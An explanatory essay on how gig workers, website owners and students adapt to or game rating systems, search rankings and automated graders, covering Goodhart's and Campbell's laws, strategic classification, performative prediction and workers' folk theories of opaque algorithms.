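# How people adapt to rating systems, search rankings and automated graders, and what this suggests about AI agents

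## What it means to adapt to an algorithm's standards

Software now rates, ranks or marks much of what people do for pay, for an audience or for a grade. Freelance and ride-hailing platforms score workers from their customers' ratings, search engines decide which web pages appear first, and schools use programs that mark written answers and student code. People whose income or grades depend on the result try to find out what raises it and change what they do. These changes sometimes improve the work and sometimes only raise the score. The same can happen when an AI model evaluates the work, and people's behaviour under the older systems gives some idea of what to expect.

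Workers on digital labour platforms, who take single jobs through an app or website, sometimes cancel a job midway when they sense that the customer is unhappy. They lose the pay but avoid a low rating, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022), a summary of field research by Hatim Rahman and Lindsey Cameron. Current Affairs' *How SEO Is Gentrifying the Internet* (2020) opens with a writer who wanted to know whether cats can eat blueberries and read a nearly 850-word article with that title without finding an answer. The opinion piece blames search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of writing or altering web pages so that search engines rank them higher. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* describes a child at an American junior high school who gets full marks from a grading program by writing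 two proper sentences followed by many keywords.

### How each system arrives at a score

Customer ratings on a gig platform do more than inform the next customer. Uber, TaskRabbit and Upwork all feed them into the software that settles how visible a worker is, who qualifies for incentives and who may stay on the platform. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, publishes the outline of its own measure, the Job Success Score. The formula in Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated* is:

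(successful contract outcomes − negative contract outcomes) / total outcomes

A freelancer with twenty contracts, all successful, scores 100%. If one of the twenty goes badly, it leaves the successes and joins the negatives, so the score falls to (19 − 1)/20, or 90%, the lowest that still qualifies for the "Top Rated" badge. A second failure brings it to 80%, and below 79% Upwork warns that new work becomes hard to find. The real calculation is less even than this, because better-paid jobs weigh more. Upwork runs it daily over the past 6, 12 and 24 months, displays the best of the three results, and ignores feedback from clients whom it has flagged for poor collaboration. Clients see the score on the freelancer's profile, and a high one also moves the freelancer up in search results, according to Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score*. With so few contracts in the sum, one angry client can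 cost a good deal more than one day's pay. (Cancelling is not an obviously safe way out on Upwork, since the score also takes account of why contracts ended.)

Google's crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page, add what they find to an index. When someone types a query, ranking software estimates what the person is looking for and orders the matching pages by many signals, which Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes in general terms. The most basic signal is whether the page contains the words of the query. Links from prominent websites count as a sign of quality, and fast loading on a phone can decide the order of pages that are otherwise about equal. The searcher's location and past searches also matter, as do aggregated records of how people have interacted with results. The weights depend on the query, so freshness counts for more in a search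 for news than in one for a dictionary definition. PageRank, the link-based method that Google launched with, has changed a lot but remains part of its core ranking. Nobody can find a page's incoming links by examining the page itself, so Google's founders had to start crawling more or less the whole web (London Review of Books, 2025).

Programs mark schoolwork in several ways. Developers of automated essay scorers have typically started with essays that people had already graded. Software measures features of each essay, such as its length, vocabulary and grammatical errors, and a statistical model learns which combinations go with high marks. A new essay then gets the mark that the model predicts a person would have given. Some newer scorers instead give a language model the whole essay and a marking guide. In programming courses, an autograder runs the student's code on prepared inputs,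 compares the outputs with the correct ones and returns a mark, often just the share of tests passed. Edgenuity, the online teaching platform in the keyword case, used a far cruder rule for questions with set keywords, giving zero to an answer with none of them and 100% to an answer with at least one. Teachers could review the marks, but students told reporters that teachers did not seem to do so.

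### The basic terms

All of this software measures a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the quality someone cares about. Upwork wants to know who does good work, so it counts contracts that ended well. Google wants to find trustworthy pages, so it counts links. A programming teacher wants code that is correct and readable, but the autograder counts passed tests. Code can pass them all and still be unreadable and wrong on every input the tests don't cover.

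Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by measurement. It can be improvement, which here means raising the score by raising the quality the score should track, or gaming, which means raising the score without raising that quality. Both raise the score, so no one can tell them apart from the score alone.

An algorithmic norm is a standard of conduct that many people follow because a scoring or ranking system rewards it, or because they believe it does. For example, most food bloggers put the recipe at the bottom of the post, below a long run of text. Elizabeth Lindemann, who runs the food blog Bowl of Delicious, explains in *Why are food blog posts so long* that readers then scroll past more advertisements and stay on the page longer, which can also help its ranking. Advertising and search ranking both sustain this norm, and it would be hard to say how much each contributes.

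### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, concluded at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audit in British universities.

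*Goodhart's law* (Central Bank Online, 2018), a first-person account evidently by Goodhart, describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Goodhart also called it "throwaway" in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*. The law's reasoning is that a statistical relationship reflects how people behave, and a target gives them a reason to behave differently. The first-person account adds that authorities that have set a target want to announce that they met it, so they may hold back when they see someone manipulating the figures. Later users of the law tend to leave this point out.

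Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a broader conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. He presented a version of the argument in 1974 and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011). According to Campbell's law, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely its use will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. Goodhart's law covers only the indicator's loss of information, while Campbell's also covers harm to the activity being measured.

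Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a department solves, are an example of both problems. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could fail to record complaints, which made the statistic inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter punishment for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which undermined justice as well as the statistic. According to the researcher whom Campbell cites, the burglar had not committed some of those burglaries.

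What counts as corruption is not always obvious. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued, with some justification, that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test, but most observers still found it scandalous. When Campbell wrote, people still disagreed about whether contractors should be allowed to drill pupils on similar items from other tests. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching but lost their value once the score became the purpose of the teaching.

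Campbell's law and Goodhart's law are less exact than the laws of physics. Neither Campbell nor Goodhart offered a way to predict how much or how quickly a given measure will become less reliable. Campbell also called the evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and thought that the US census and cost-of-living index had stayed relatively free of distortion.

### Four ways to respond to a score

Suppose the owner of a small pet-care site has a page on whether cats can eat blueberries, and hardly anyone finds it on Google.

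The owner of a web page about cat health might ask a veterinarian the question the page is meant to answer, put the answer in the first line and cut whatever does not help a worried cat owner. If the page then ranks higher, its owner has adapted to the algorithm by improving the page. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* says that useful content will probably help a site more than anything else it recommends.

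Gaming the ranking would leave the reader no better informed. The owner could repeat "can cats eat blueberries" in every other sentence, pay bloggers for links, or move the page to a web address made up of those words. The first two tactics worked for marketers for years. Google's spam policies now ban keyword stuffing, and Google penalises paid link schemes and uses a separate system to limit how much a page gains from an address designed to match a query.

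People also waste effort when they guess wrongly what a system rewards. A site owner who has heard that Google prefers long articles may pad a page to 1,500 words. Google's guide says that length alone doesn't matter for ranking, and it gives no target, minimum or maximum. The owner may also fill in the "keywords" tag in the page's code, which Google Search does not use. If the guide is right, neither change improves the page's ranking, and the padding makes the page worse for readers. This response is easy to confuse with gaming because the intention may be the same. The difference is whether the system rewards the act, and outsiders often cannot tell. They have only Google's word that length doesn't matter, because its ranking formula is secret. The guide also acknowledges that a page with more varied wording has more chances to match a search, and Lindemann's reasons for writing long posts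 include extra room for advertisements. So padding a page might do nothing for its ranking, improve it slightly, or be a sound way to fit in more advertisements.

Last, the owner can withdraw by blocking Google's crawlers, which Google allows, and relying on a newsletter or word of mouth. Most sites that did this would lose a large share of their readers. Gig workers can leave their platforms too, and some former Uber and Lyft drivers in New York have done so by starting worker-owned cooperatives.

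Cancelling one job to avoid a bad rating counts as gaming rather than withdrawal, because the worker stays on the platform and keeps a high average without doing better work. Campbell describes similar behavior at an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming".

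### When a countermeasure counts as a success

When platforms, search companies and schools discover that people are gaming a score, they usually change the score or the rules around it. Three tests show whether the change worked or only sounded sensible.

The change has to have been in real use, with something at stake for the people under it. A measure can look sound simply because nothing depends on it. Campbell gives the example of Chicago, where people trusted the census and distrusted the vote count, even though voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had almost none. Votes decided jobs, money and power, so people had worked hard to corrupt them. Hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before Campbell wrote. A new scoring rule tested only on laboratory volunteers or in a simulation can look sound for the same reason.

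Gaming or harm also has to fall without causing greater harm elsewhere. In 2018 and 2019 Google began to give more weight to credentials and citations on pages about health, money and safety. According to an article in Current Affairs, the change made search results more alike and left many freelance writers without work, because even a short piece on blackheads now needed a doctor's name on it to rank. The article is a polemic and has no figures, so it cannot settle whether more reliable medical pages justified these losses, but it does describe harms that a count of bad pages would miss. Evidence of this has to come from outside the score, as it did in Texarkana, where an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were teaching.

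The effect also has to last after people have adjusted. Early in the Vietnam War, estimates of enemy casualties were unverifiable and implausibly high, so the US military replaced them with a stricter count of bodies left on the battlefield. This was a reasonable way to curb exaggeration, but the military also began to judge battalions by the count. Senior officers passed the pressure down to field commanders, and having bodies to count became an aim in its own right. Campbell saw that pressure as a cause of the killings at My Lai.

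How long researchers should wait before measuring adaptation depends on how quickly people can learn what the new rule rewards. Google tells site owners that a change to a page may take from a few hours to several months to show in its results, so a study that stops after a few weeks could easily measure writers who don't yet know which of their old habits still help their ranking.

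## Why people who are scored change what they do

People who want a higher score can usually get it in more than one way, and some ways take much less effort than others. Economists and computer scientists have modelled the choice as a comparison of effort and reward. Their models leave out a lot about real people, but with little more than subtraction they show why a bonus can make work worse and why a stricter rule ends up burdening honest people.

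### Paying for the part of a job that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Both can happen at once, because a teacher's attention is limited and a bonus for one task draws it away from the others.

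Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures, and t₂ into thinking skills, which no test measures. The school gets a benefit B(t₁, t₂), the teacher bears a cost C(t₁, t₂), and pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus of α per unit of measured result. Leaving aside risk (noisy test scores make a bonus less attractive to a cautious teacher), the best bonus for school and teacher together is:

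α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. The fraction is the amount of effort on thinking skills that the teacher drops for each unit added to basic skills, and it depends on how the burden on the teacher grows with effort. Suppose a unit of basic-skills teaching is worth 10 and displaces half a unit of thinking-skills teaching. If thinking-skills teaching is worth 16 a unit, the bonus should be 10 − 8, or 2. If it is worth 20 a unit, the bonus should be zero, even when the test measures basic skills perfectly.

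The result is more extreme when the unmeasured work is essential and time spent on one task reduces the time left for another. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous and careful. In the model, any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to focus entirely on speed, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. This conclusion depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. They cite studies that fit the theory, in which electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, when each salesperson's sales were harder to measure.

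### A pass mark and two ways to reach it

An employer can drop a bonus, but a search engine has to rank pages and a school has to decide who passes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models how people respond to the rules used for such decisions. In its opening example, a school uses the number of books in a child's home to decide admissions, because that number predicts success. Parents who know this can improve their child's chances by filling the attic with books that nobody reads.

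In the model, a scorer publishes a rule f. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ that makes f(x′) − c(x, x′) as large as possible. If a good decision is worth G more than a bad one, the person makes the cheapest change that works, provided that it costs less than G, and otherwise stays put. (Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so their G is 2.)

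Suppose a program marks essays with a pass mark of 70, and one student's essay would get 60. Passing is worth 25 units of effort to the student. Each extra point takes 3 units if the student learns to write better, or 1 if the student pads the essay with long words and unnecessary paragraphs. Gaining ten points by learning would take 30 units, which is more than the pass is worth. Padding would take 10 and leave the student 15 ahead, so the student pads.

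A teacher who notices this may raise the pass mark. The table adds a second student, who can write an essay that scores 70 without padding. The teacher wants only this student to pass.

| Pass mark | Student who starts at 60 | Student who starts at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Pads at a cost of 10 and passes | Passes at no cost |
| 80 | Pads at a cost of 20 and passes | Pads at a cost of 10 and passes |
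| 90 | Gives up, since padding would cost 30 | Pads at a cost of 20 and passes |

Raising the mark to 80 doesn't help the teacher. The same two students pass, and the stronger one now has to pad too. At 90, only the stronger student passes, which is the result the teacher wants. A mark of 85 would have been enough. For the weaker student, padding from 60 to 85 takes exactly as much effort as a pass is worth, and the model assumes that people don't bother in that case. Raising the mark above 85 only makes the stronger student pad more, and at 95 that student gives up too.

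### What a stricter rule costs honest people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, have a measure for what happened to the stronger student. The social burden of a rule is the average cost that deserving people would have to pay to get accepted:

B₊(f) = E[b_f(x) | y = 1]

Here b_f(x) is the minimum cost of a change that gets person x accepted, and y = 1 for people who deserve to be accepted. In the example, the burden is 0 at a mark of 70, 10 at 80, 15 at 85 and 20 at 90.

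Milli and colleagues proved that the trade-off holds whenever looking more deserving always takes effort, and takes more the further one goes. Any rule that is more accurate than the one a scorer would choose if nobody gamed it also imposes a higher burden. They object that earlier work counted only the scorer's accuracy and so recommended the strictest rule worth considering. They don't conclude that scorers should ignore gaming, but suggest that a rule in between might be better. With only two students, no pass mark in between helps, because both pass at any mark below 85. In a large class, each rise in the mark would screen out a few more weak students, so a school could stop partway.

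A higher pass mark is hardest on people who refuse to game the grading. Suppose the teacher raises the mark to 80 to keep weak writers out, and the stronger student thinks padding is dishonest and will raise their score only by learning. Gaining ten points that way takes 30 units of effort, so this student gives up. The weaker student pads, which takes 20 units, and is the only one to pass.

Equally good people also differ in how much effort they need to raise their scores. If another student starts at 70 but needs 2 units of effort for each point gained by padding, reaching 85 would take 30 units, and the student gives up. Milli and colleagues show that this kind of gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the scorer becomes more accurate.

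Money is one source of such gaps. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models university applicants who can retake an entrance test, where both study and retakes cost poorer students more. Some universities "superscore", combining an applicant's best maths result with their best verbal result even if they come from different days. In the model, superscoring leads applicants to prepare less for the first sitting and, if they were lucky in one subject, to study only the other before the second. Submitted scores can rise while total learning falls, and applicants who can afford a retake benefit most. Counting only the best complete sitting measures ability more accurately but shuts out able students who can't afford to prepare for both subjects at once.

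### When a score leads people to do the real work

If the pass mark returns to 70, good teaching reduces the effort of learning a point to 2 units, and a better program raises the effort of padding one to 3, the weaker student can reach 70 with 20 units of effort by learning or 30 by padding. The student learns, because a pass is worth 25 units of effort.

Neither change would have been enough alone. If learning takes 2 units of effort and padding still takes 1, the student pads. If padding takes 3 and learning still takes 3, either option takes 30 in total and the student gives up. A school that only makes cheating harder may therefore reduce cheating without increasing learning.

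The model of Hardt and colleagues would count all of this as gaming, because the scorer wants to judge people as they were before they changed anything. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, treat some effort as worthwhile and ask when a scoring rule can get people to make it. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counted, a student would gain more from an hour of cheating than from an hour of study.

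To match one hour of study on both pieces of work, however, a student would need two thirds of an hour of cheating and two thirds of an hour of copying, or an hour and twenty minutes in all. Study is the better use of time as long as the teacher balances the weights. If grades are simple weighted sums of points, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds will do. If study added only 1 point to each, cheating and copying would match it in forty minutes, and no weighting could make study worthwhile. The general condition for this example is:

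(study points on test / cheating points on test) + (study points on homework / copying points on homework) ≥ 1

Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any rule that rewards better results can induce a given pattern of effort, some weighted sum of the measures can too, so scorers don't need complicated formulas. The same reasoning suggests that a review site should rank restaurants by both ratings and number of visitors, since a better restaurant gets more of each and a fake review raises only the ratings. But the scorer needs to know roughly how much each kind of effort adds to each measure, which is hard to know outside a classroom.

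### When the scorer adjusts too

Companies retrain scoring software on recent data, and by then the data include people's responses to the last version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this loop. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a bank decides that a borrower is risky, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. Write θ for the settings of a rule and D(θ) for the data that people produce once it is in use. Retraining then works like this:

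θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ)

A rule is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable rule if, roughly, small changes in the rule lead to small changes in behaviour. The precise condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit, β is how strongly a shift in the data affects the training, and γ is how sharply error rises as the rule moves away from its best setting. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is one half, the distance at least halves each time.

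The two students break this condition. At a mark of 85, the teacher sees one essay at 60 and one at 85, and might reasonably think a mark of 75 would separate them just as well. But at 75 both students pad to 75, and the teacher has to raise the mark again. Even lowering the mark from 85 to 84 moves the weaker student's essay from 60 to 84. A large class would respond more smoothly, because only a few students would be close to giving up. In a simulation of credit scoring by Perdomo and colleagues, retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers could change their features only slightly, and diverged when they could change them a lot. The simulation used real borrowers' records, but a formula generated their responses.

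A stable rule also need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose two groups start with a 70% and a 30% chance of some outcome, and each prediction moves the true chance away from 50% by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which match the true chances exactly. But the average squared error would be lower with predictions of about 83% and 17%. These predictions overshoot the true chances, but they make outcomes more certain and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, call this steering, as opposed to learning, and connect it with the power of digital platforms over their users.

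When there are many scorers, the loop can also end badly for everyone. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and borrowers whose strategies become more common when they do better than average. Lenders are either moderate or strict. Good borrowers either change nothing or go to extra trouble to look better, and bad borrowers either fake improvement or really improve. When moderate lenders can't detect faking and half of the borrowers are good, every starting point tested leads to strict lenders, good borrowers who go to extra trouble to look better and bad borrowers who fake. If moderate lenders can detect all faking, 96% of starting points lead to moderate lenders, good borrowers who change nothing and bad borrowers who improve.

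Surprisingly, when 85% of borrowers were good and cheating could not be reliably detected, lenders that adapted five times as fast were more likely to end up with moderate standards and be cheated. This happened from 52% of starting points instead of 30%. This is probably because strict lenders lose good customers who haven't yet adapted, so fast-adapting lenders relax their standards before those customers change. Couto and colleagues note that faster updating reduced risk for both sides in an earlier model with a single decision-maker, so this result does not settle the case for slow retraining.

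### Secrecy and disclosure

All of these calculations, apart from the general theory of retraining, assume that people know the rule. Scorers often keep rules secret to stop people from adapting to them. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them by watching decisions. In Germany, a project collected people's data to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

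People who learn a secret rule usually learn it imperfectly. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the scorer's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the rule and f̂ is what people think it is. Suppose the pass mark is 85 and both students believe it is 84. Both pad to 84 and fail. The stronger student has spent 14 for nothing, and the teacher's error rate has gone from zero to one half. A mistake of one point does so much damage because people who adjust to a rule stop right at the line.

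Secrecy can also help the scorer. If the pass mark is 70 and both students think it is 60, the weaker one sees no need to pad and fails, as the teacher wanted. Ghalme and colleagues accept that secrecy can help, but they analyse scorers who have already set a rule with gaming in mind, as with the mark of 85, and their results for those scorers are mostly unfavourable to secrecy. In their experiments on loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections. But Ling and colleagues cite a 2026 model of admissions contests in which hiding score information raises overall effort, though it assumes that all applicants are alike.

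Disclosure can also mean telling rejected people what they could do to get accepted. When strict lenders did this in Couto and colleagues' model, most starting points led bad borrowers to improve, although good borrowers still paid to look better. From other starting points, the population cycled: lenders relaxed, faking grew, lenders tightened and borrowers improved again. This version assumes that lenders can tell when people they have advised are faking, which real lenders may not be able to do.

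### People who copy, compete or miscalculate

Many people copy what worked for a friend without studying the scoring rule. If the pass mark is 70, a friend who started at 65 can pass by adding five points' worth of padding, but a student at 60 who adds the same padding will still fail. Couto and colleagues report that in earlier models that included imitation, more copying meant less damage to the scorer's accuracy.

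Competition increases the effort that gaming takes. If there is one place and the higher score wins it, the weaker student is willing to pad their score to almost 85. A stronger student who goes first has to reach 85 to be safe, which takes 15 units of effort, even though there is no pass mark. People who act together may be able to change the rule itself, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss as algorithmic collective action.

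Milli and colleagues doubt that people work out their best response. If the weaker student underestimates the effort, or badly wants to pass, that student may spend 30 units of effort padding to 90 and get in, and the mark no longer does what the teacher chose it for. The exact thresholds in these models therefore deserve less trust than the general prediction that people pad less when padding takes more effort. Performative prediction avoids part of the problem. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out, it assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly with the rule, and requires no account of what people want. However, it can't explain why they change.

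Scorers also have trouble working out the best rule. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for simple kinds of cost, such as the price of extra books, but proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes finding the best rule as computationally intractable. An approximate answer may still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, and it beat a standard classifier even when they got the spammers' costs substantially wrong and assumed only a little gaming.

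## How people work out what a hidden algorithm rewards

The students in the pass-mark examples knew how the program marked essays, or were wrong by only a few points. Most people who face a real score know far less. Freelancers may not know which parts of their work count, and the owners of web pages see only which page came first. They form a folk theory, which is their own account, right or wrong, of how the algorithm works. They build it from trial and error, from watching who succeeds, from what other users tell them, and from guesses based on what they think machines are like.

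### Freelancers and an unexplained score

In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on a labour platform for more than three years, using interviews, archival data and observations as a registered user. Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* describes the platform's original method as fairly clear, with each project earning a score and expensive projects counting for more. Freelancers found this easy to game. Nearly all had close to five stars, so the ratings gave clients and the platform's matching software very little information. The platform then switched to an algorithm with hidden criteria, and far fewer freelancers got the highest scores. That made them easier to tell apart, though it doesn't show that better freelancers got higher scores.

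In *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021), Rahman describes what happened to freelancers' scores when a project ended. Some scores rose, some didn't move, and some fell even though the freelancer could find nothing wrong with the project. One of the most successful freelancers compared the score to a class grade based on unknown criteria. Freelancers who thought they had worked out the algorithm had trouble confirming it, because the algorithm had changed or seemed to treat other people differently. They also had no way to appeal or ask for an explanation. According to Gaskell, Rahman was most surprised that the best and most experienced freelancers didn't necessarily have any advantage in figuring out the algorithm.

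People can draw the wrong conclusion about what raises their score even when part of the formula is published. Upwork displays the best of a freelancer's 6-, 12- and 24-month scores. Suppose a freelancer completes five contracts of equal weight every six months, and one goes badly. For the next six months the score is 60% over the shortest period, 80% over the middle one and 90% over the longest, so clients see 90%. Then the bad contract drops out of the six-month calculation and the displayed score jumps to 100%. If the freelancer started answering messages within the hour the same week, the quick replies will seem to have caused the rise. In *Invisible cages*, a doctoral thesis on one of the world's largest online labour markets, Rahman (2019) calls this kind of response "superstitious reactivity", because people could never verify whether their actions had contributed to their success.

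Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, and others limited what they did on the platform. The choice depended on how well they were doing, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had already fallen. Gaskell reports that highly rated freelancers who earned much of their income there tended to experiment after a drop, hoping to get their old score back. Those whose score hadn't dropped tended to limit their activity to protect it. This is a reasonable precaution, because another contract can lower a perfect score of 100% but can't raise it. But it also gave these freelancers little chance to find out how the score worked.

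How much freelancers depended on the platform also affected how they tried to escape the score. In Rahman's blog summary, those who relied on the platform and had seen their scores fall tried to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, which could get them suspended. Those who didn't rely on it looked for other sources of gig work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients. Gaskell instead lists moving clients off the platform as a way of holding back. The accounts may be compatible, since a freelancer could well do this while also experimenting, but it's not entirely clear which freelancers used which tactic.

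### Where experience does help

Delivery workers seem to learn more from experience than Rahman's freelancers could. In *Learning on the Go*, Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) analysed about 1.2 million orders that 5,292 gig workers completed in New York City over 364 days. The workers pick items from shop shelves and drive them to customers. Their app lists all the available orders in an area, with each order's estimated pay, contents, addresses and delivery window. Workers can take any of them, but the app tags some as recommended, based on things like the worker's location, past performance and customer ratings.

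Newcomers relied more on the recommendations than experienced workers, who more often chose for themselves. Jiang and Sinchaisri also modelled each choice against the other orders available at the time, and found that workers at every level of experience strongly preferred familiar stores, top performers most of all. This was somewhat unexpected, because earlier research had found that new gig workers explore unfamiliar areas, which hurts them at first but helps them later.

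Among 1,131 new workers, the share of deliveries made on time rose over roughly the first 350 orders. It dipped slightly early on, around the time the app began to offer pairs of orders to deliver together. Some of the rise may have come from weaker workers quitting. In a regression that allows for lasting differences between workers and between stores, the share still rose, but slowly, by about 0.6 of a percentage point for every 100 earlier orders at the same store.

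Workers who choose for themselves don't necessarily have better judgement. Jiang and Sinchaisri suggest that experienced workers may find the software's recommendations less useful, or may have developed preferences that it doesn't take into account.

These workers learned mostly about stores, routes and their own limits. They could see the pay before they accepted an order and knew the same day whether they had delivered it late. They could get better at the job without knowing why the app had tagged one order and not another. Rahman's freelancers needed to understand the scoring rule itself, but they had only a score that changed for reasons they couldn't see.

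### Rumours, tips and guesses

A cable technician finished a repair and asked the customer for a rating of 9 out of 10, saying that a glitch recorded every 10 as a 1. The customer, a journalist, describes the request in the Daily Herald's *The gnawing anxiety of having an algorithm as a boss*. The journalist learned from other people that technicians at the company, Spectrum, had been asking for this for at least two years. A Spectrum representative replied that the technicians were worrying over nothing, that the company had moved away from the ten-point scale, and that it did not tie customer feedback to individual technicians' pay.

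The technicians didn't need to be sure of the rumour to act on it. Suppose a happy customer gives whatever rating the technician asks for, and the technician wants the highest average. Asking for a 9 gets a 9. If p is the chance that the glitch is real, asking for a 10 gets, on average:

10 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 10 − 9p

Suppose technicians hear a rumour that the rating system records a customer's 10 as a 1. If the rumour has probability p of being true, a 10 is worth 10 − 9p on average, which is less than 9 whenever p is greater than 1/9. A technician who gives the rumour only a one in five chance of being true should therefore still ask customers for a 9. If all the technicians do this, hardly any customer gives a 10, so nobody finds out how the system records one. Anticipatory compliance, where workers obey rules they assume an algorithm enforces before any penalty, can persist for the same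 reason, because workers who always obey a rule don't find out whether it is enforced.

Freelancers also learn from coaches and online forums. On Upwork, they bid for jobs with tokens called Connects and can pay to "boost" a proposal to make clients more likely to see it. Creativepool quotes an Upwork coach who noticed that freelancers who buy Connects and bid often seem to get more interviews. The coach thought it "makes financial sense for Upwork" to promote people who pay more. The coach may be right, but people who bid more often would get more interviews even if Upwork didn't promote them. For example, a freelancer who gets four interviews from 40 bids has the same success rate as one who gets one interview from ten. To test the theory, the coach would have to compare interviews per bid and leave out boosted proposals, since Upwork openly sells extra visibility for those.

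Forums also tend to attract unusual cases. Creativepool describes a discussion in which a freelancer with a 100% score and more than $500,000 in earnings reported a very bad year after a change to the algorithm. Other freelancers have good reason to take this seriously, but people whose income stayed the same are less likely to post. Someone who reads only the complaints could easily conclude that the change hurt everyone, or hurt top freelancers in particular.

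The coach's theory starts from a guess about the company's motives, and other people start from ideas about software in general. Someone new to a system has little else to go on, whether it is a search engine or an AI model. The Daily Herald article mentions two academic papers on Facebook users' theories about what the feed favours. Users of the same system can also disagree about what its scores are for. Bellesia (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, studied freelancers on a major platform through 66 interviews, the freelancers' profiles and 190 articles from the platform's blog. According to a summary by the Journal of Management Studies, some freelancers saw the scores as a way to become more visible and tried to manipulate the calculation, while others saw the scores as "rules of the game".

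People can sometimes test a theory together. The Daily Herald describes Uber drivers in a Washington parking lot who turned off their apps together so that the pricing software would detect a shortage and raise fares. Organisers shouted when to switch off and on again. The drivers could watch the fare on their phones, so they found out whether the tactic worked sooner than any freelancer did on the platform Rahman studied. Alex Rosenblat, who wrote a book about Uber, thinks such efforts won't work in the long run because drivers face "a system that is constantly experimenting on you".

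### Copying the winner

Search engines hide their formulas but show everyone the results. If a page comes first, its competitors can read it and try to imitate it. In 2017 Nimrod Raifer and colleagues had students compete to write the highest-ranked document for a query, and found that the students tended to copy content from documents that had ranked highly before. The researchers also used game theory to show why copying makes sense when the formula is secret.

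Suppose a search engine favours pages that use the query's words a certain number of times, and marks pages down for using them more or less often. Nobody outside the company knows the ideal number, but the last page to rank first used them eight times. An author who uses them nine times will beat that page if the ideal is nine or more, and lose to it if the ideal is eight or fewer. An author who uses them eight times will tie with it either way. Raifer and colleagues framed this in terms of regret, the gap between what people got and what they could have got with the best choice. Copying the last winner minimises the largest possible regret, and when everyone does it, nobody can reduce theirs by doing something else.

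Copying from higher-ranked documents can work very well. Goren and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, entered a bot in competitions against students for 15 queries. The bot replaced one short passage in its document with a passage from a higher-ranked one. It didn't know the ranking formula, but they had trained it to choose swaps that were likely to raise the ranking and still fit the surrounding text. Its documents moved up more than the students' did and stayed as relevant to the query as before, while the students' changes made theirs less relevant.

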